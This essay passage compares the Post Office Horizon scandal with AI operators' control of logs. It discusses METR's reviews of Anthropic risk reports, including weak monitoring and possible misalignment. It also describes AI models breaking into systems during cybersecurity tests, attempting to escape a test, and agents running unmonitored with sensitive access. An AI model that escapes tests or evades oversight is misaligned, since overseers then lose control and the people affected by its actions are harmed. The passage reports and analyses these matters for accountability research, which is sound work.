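Fujitsu held the complete transaction records. The Post Office could request extracts, but its contract limited how many it could have without paying extra. Branch managers could see the shortfall and print reports of recent transactions. The technical experts in the case agreed that managers could identify some causes of a shortfall from these reports, but that others would be difficult or impossible to find. Fujitsu's staff could also insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the manager knowing, which the Post Office had denied for years.

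People at both Fujitsu and the Post Office knew about faults in Horizon. Fujitsu's support staff kept a Known Error Log, which described problems they had seen and how to handle them. In 2010, employees of Fujitsu and the Post Office discussed a bug that had put the accounts of about 60 branches out of step with the central system. Their notes, which Fraser quotes, record that the affected branches couldn't see the error code. The notes also list the risks if the problem became widely known: branches might lose confidence in Horizon, and managers disputing its figures in court might use the information.

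Evidence at the inquiry showed that a report on this bug had reached the Post Office's lawyers in October 2010, days before the trial of Seema Misra, a manager who blamed Horizon for missing money. The jury convicted her without hearing about the bug, and the Court of Appeal overturned the conviction in 2021.

The judgment came 20 years after Horizon's introduction. The magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven managers in 2009. Under pressure from members of Parliament, the Post Office hired the forensic accountants Second Sight in 2012, but it ended their work in 2015 after they became critical. A lawsuit by 555 claimants finally forced disclosure, though the Post Office at first resisted handing over the Known Error Log. Once the claimants' expert had Fujitsu's records, he could trace specific bugs to individual branches. Fraser compared the Post Office's denials to "maintaining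 that the earth is flat" and found that the first version of Horizon had not been remotely robust.

The claimants settled for £57.75 million, most of which went on legal costs. Williams later estimated that about 1,000 people had been convicted using Horizon data. He found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the first version of Horizon could produce errors, while the Post Office kept insisting that the data was accurate.

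A wrong answer about a train ticket is a much smaller matter, and the two systems also differ in ways that affect who can find an error:

| | Horizon | Train company's phone assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the full log | Fujitsu, with extracts for the Post Office | The train company and its suppliers |
| What the affected person sees | The shortfall and some recent transactions | Only the spoken answer |
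| First sign of an error | A demand for money | A refused refund, perhaps weeks later |
| What the operator can do to that person | Demand payment, end the contract, prosecute | Refuse the refund |
| Skill needed to read the log | Knowledge of the software | Knowledge of the ticket rules |

The Post Office had far more power over its managers than a train company has over its passengers, who can complain to a regulator without risking their livelihood. An AI assistant's log is also mostly ordinary language, which software can search quickly. But the managers who used Horizon at least knew that something was wrong. They had a figure to dispute and a strong reason to find one another, whereas 200 passengers who each lose £100 may never learn that the same thing happened to others.

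Horizon is famous because it went so badly, so we can't use it to estimate how often operators hide faults. But it weakens the assumption that an operator with the logs and clear warnings will eventually correct its errors. The people who discussed the 2010 bug understood what it did to the branches and what the Post Office stood to lose if the branches found out.

### What METR could see and what it could publish

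An operator can show private evidence to a few outsiders without publishing it. Anthropic has done this with METR several times. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the company shared an unredacted version of its February report on Claude Opus 4.6 and other materials. In October, METR reviewed part of the company's August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses the company's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions.

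Jurkovic and colleagues based their October review solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes after the company's feedback, and none altered the review's conclusions.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public report would therefore have come away with too favorable an impression, and only the review revealed this. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the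 examples, but readers of a redacted report can't tell whether the missing parts would reassure or worry them.

Anthropic later gave METR more access. Kanehiro Akinai (2026), editor of a Japanese news site, reports that the company gave six METR staff members nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team, along with company hardware and a place to work. METR used its broad access to non-public data to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

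METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could accelerate other AI developers. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing information. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

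The wider access led to a partial disagreement with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The public can read this conclusion but can't check most of the evidence behind it, so readers have to rely on METR, as a patient relies on a doctor to have checked the scribe's note.

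Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke its access at any time, and the two organizations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

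The October review criticized the company while the company held a veto, which is some evidence against the charge that METR can't be critical. But Gyges's point about authority still holds. Second Sight also reported faults while the Post Office was paying for its work, and the Post Office could end the arrangement. A right of access that the operator can't withdraw would require a law or a binding contract.

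Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a different problem, the lack of accepted standards for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Without them, an auditor must rely on judgment, and Cotra argues that nobody can develop such standards while the evidence stays private. This is much less of a problem for a help line, because an auditor can compare each answer in the train company's logs with the published refund rules, and two auditors should nearly always agree.

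### Operators that published their own errors

Some operators look for errors and disclose them. No outsider seems to have known about the 11 months without filters before Anthropic described them in its risk report. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other lapses from the company's report, including one in which unmonitored AI agents had access to sensitive resources and another in which the company trained a model directly on misaligned behavior.

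Anthropic also notified everyone affected by the four break-in incidents during its cybersecurity tests. Those who had noticed nothing might otherwise never have found out. It published the full transcript of the incident it considers most worrying. It also corrected the cause with new software that, according to the company, blocks a model's attempt to break out of a test before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

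One company's disclosure can also help another. If OpenAI had settled its incident privately with Hugging Face, Anthropic might have taken longer to search its old transcripts and find the break-ins it had overlooked.

These examples are strong evidence that an operator can act against its short-term interest, but weaker evidence that operators generally do. We know about them because the companies chose to publish them, and we can't count the errors that companies found but didn't disclose. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell their products partly on trust, and governments and journalists watch them closely. The two companies had to contact only a few organizations. Apple, by comparison, took about five weeks to switch off its false news summaries after the BBC told it about the problem.

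For ordinary errors, a duty to tell people would probably work better than relying on goodwill. American hospitals must notify patients whose medical data has been exposed within 60 days of discovering the breach. Companies seem to have no similar general duty to customers who get a wrong answer from their AI systems. The hospital rule also gives hospitals less reason to avoid looking for breaches, because the 60 days begin when the hospital knew about the breach or would have known with reasonable diligence. Under a similar rule, a train company that never checked its logs could still miss the deadline for notifying passengers.
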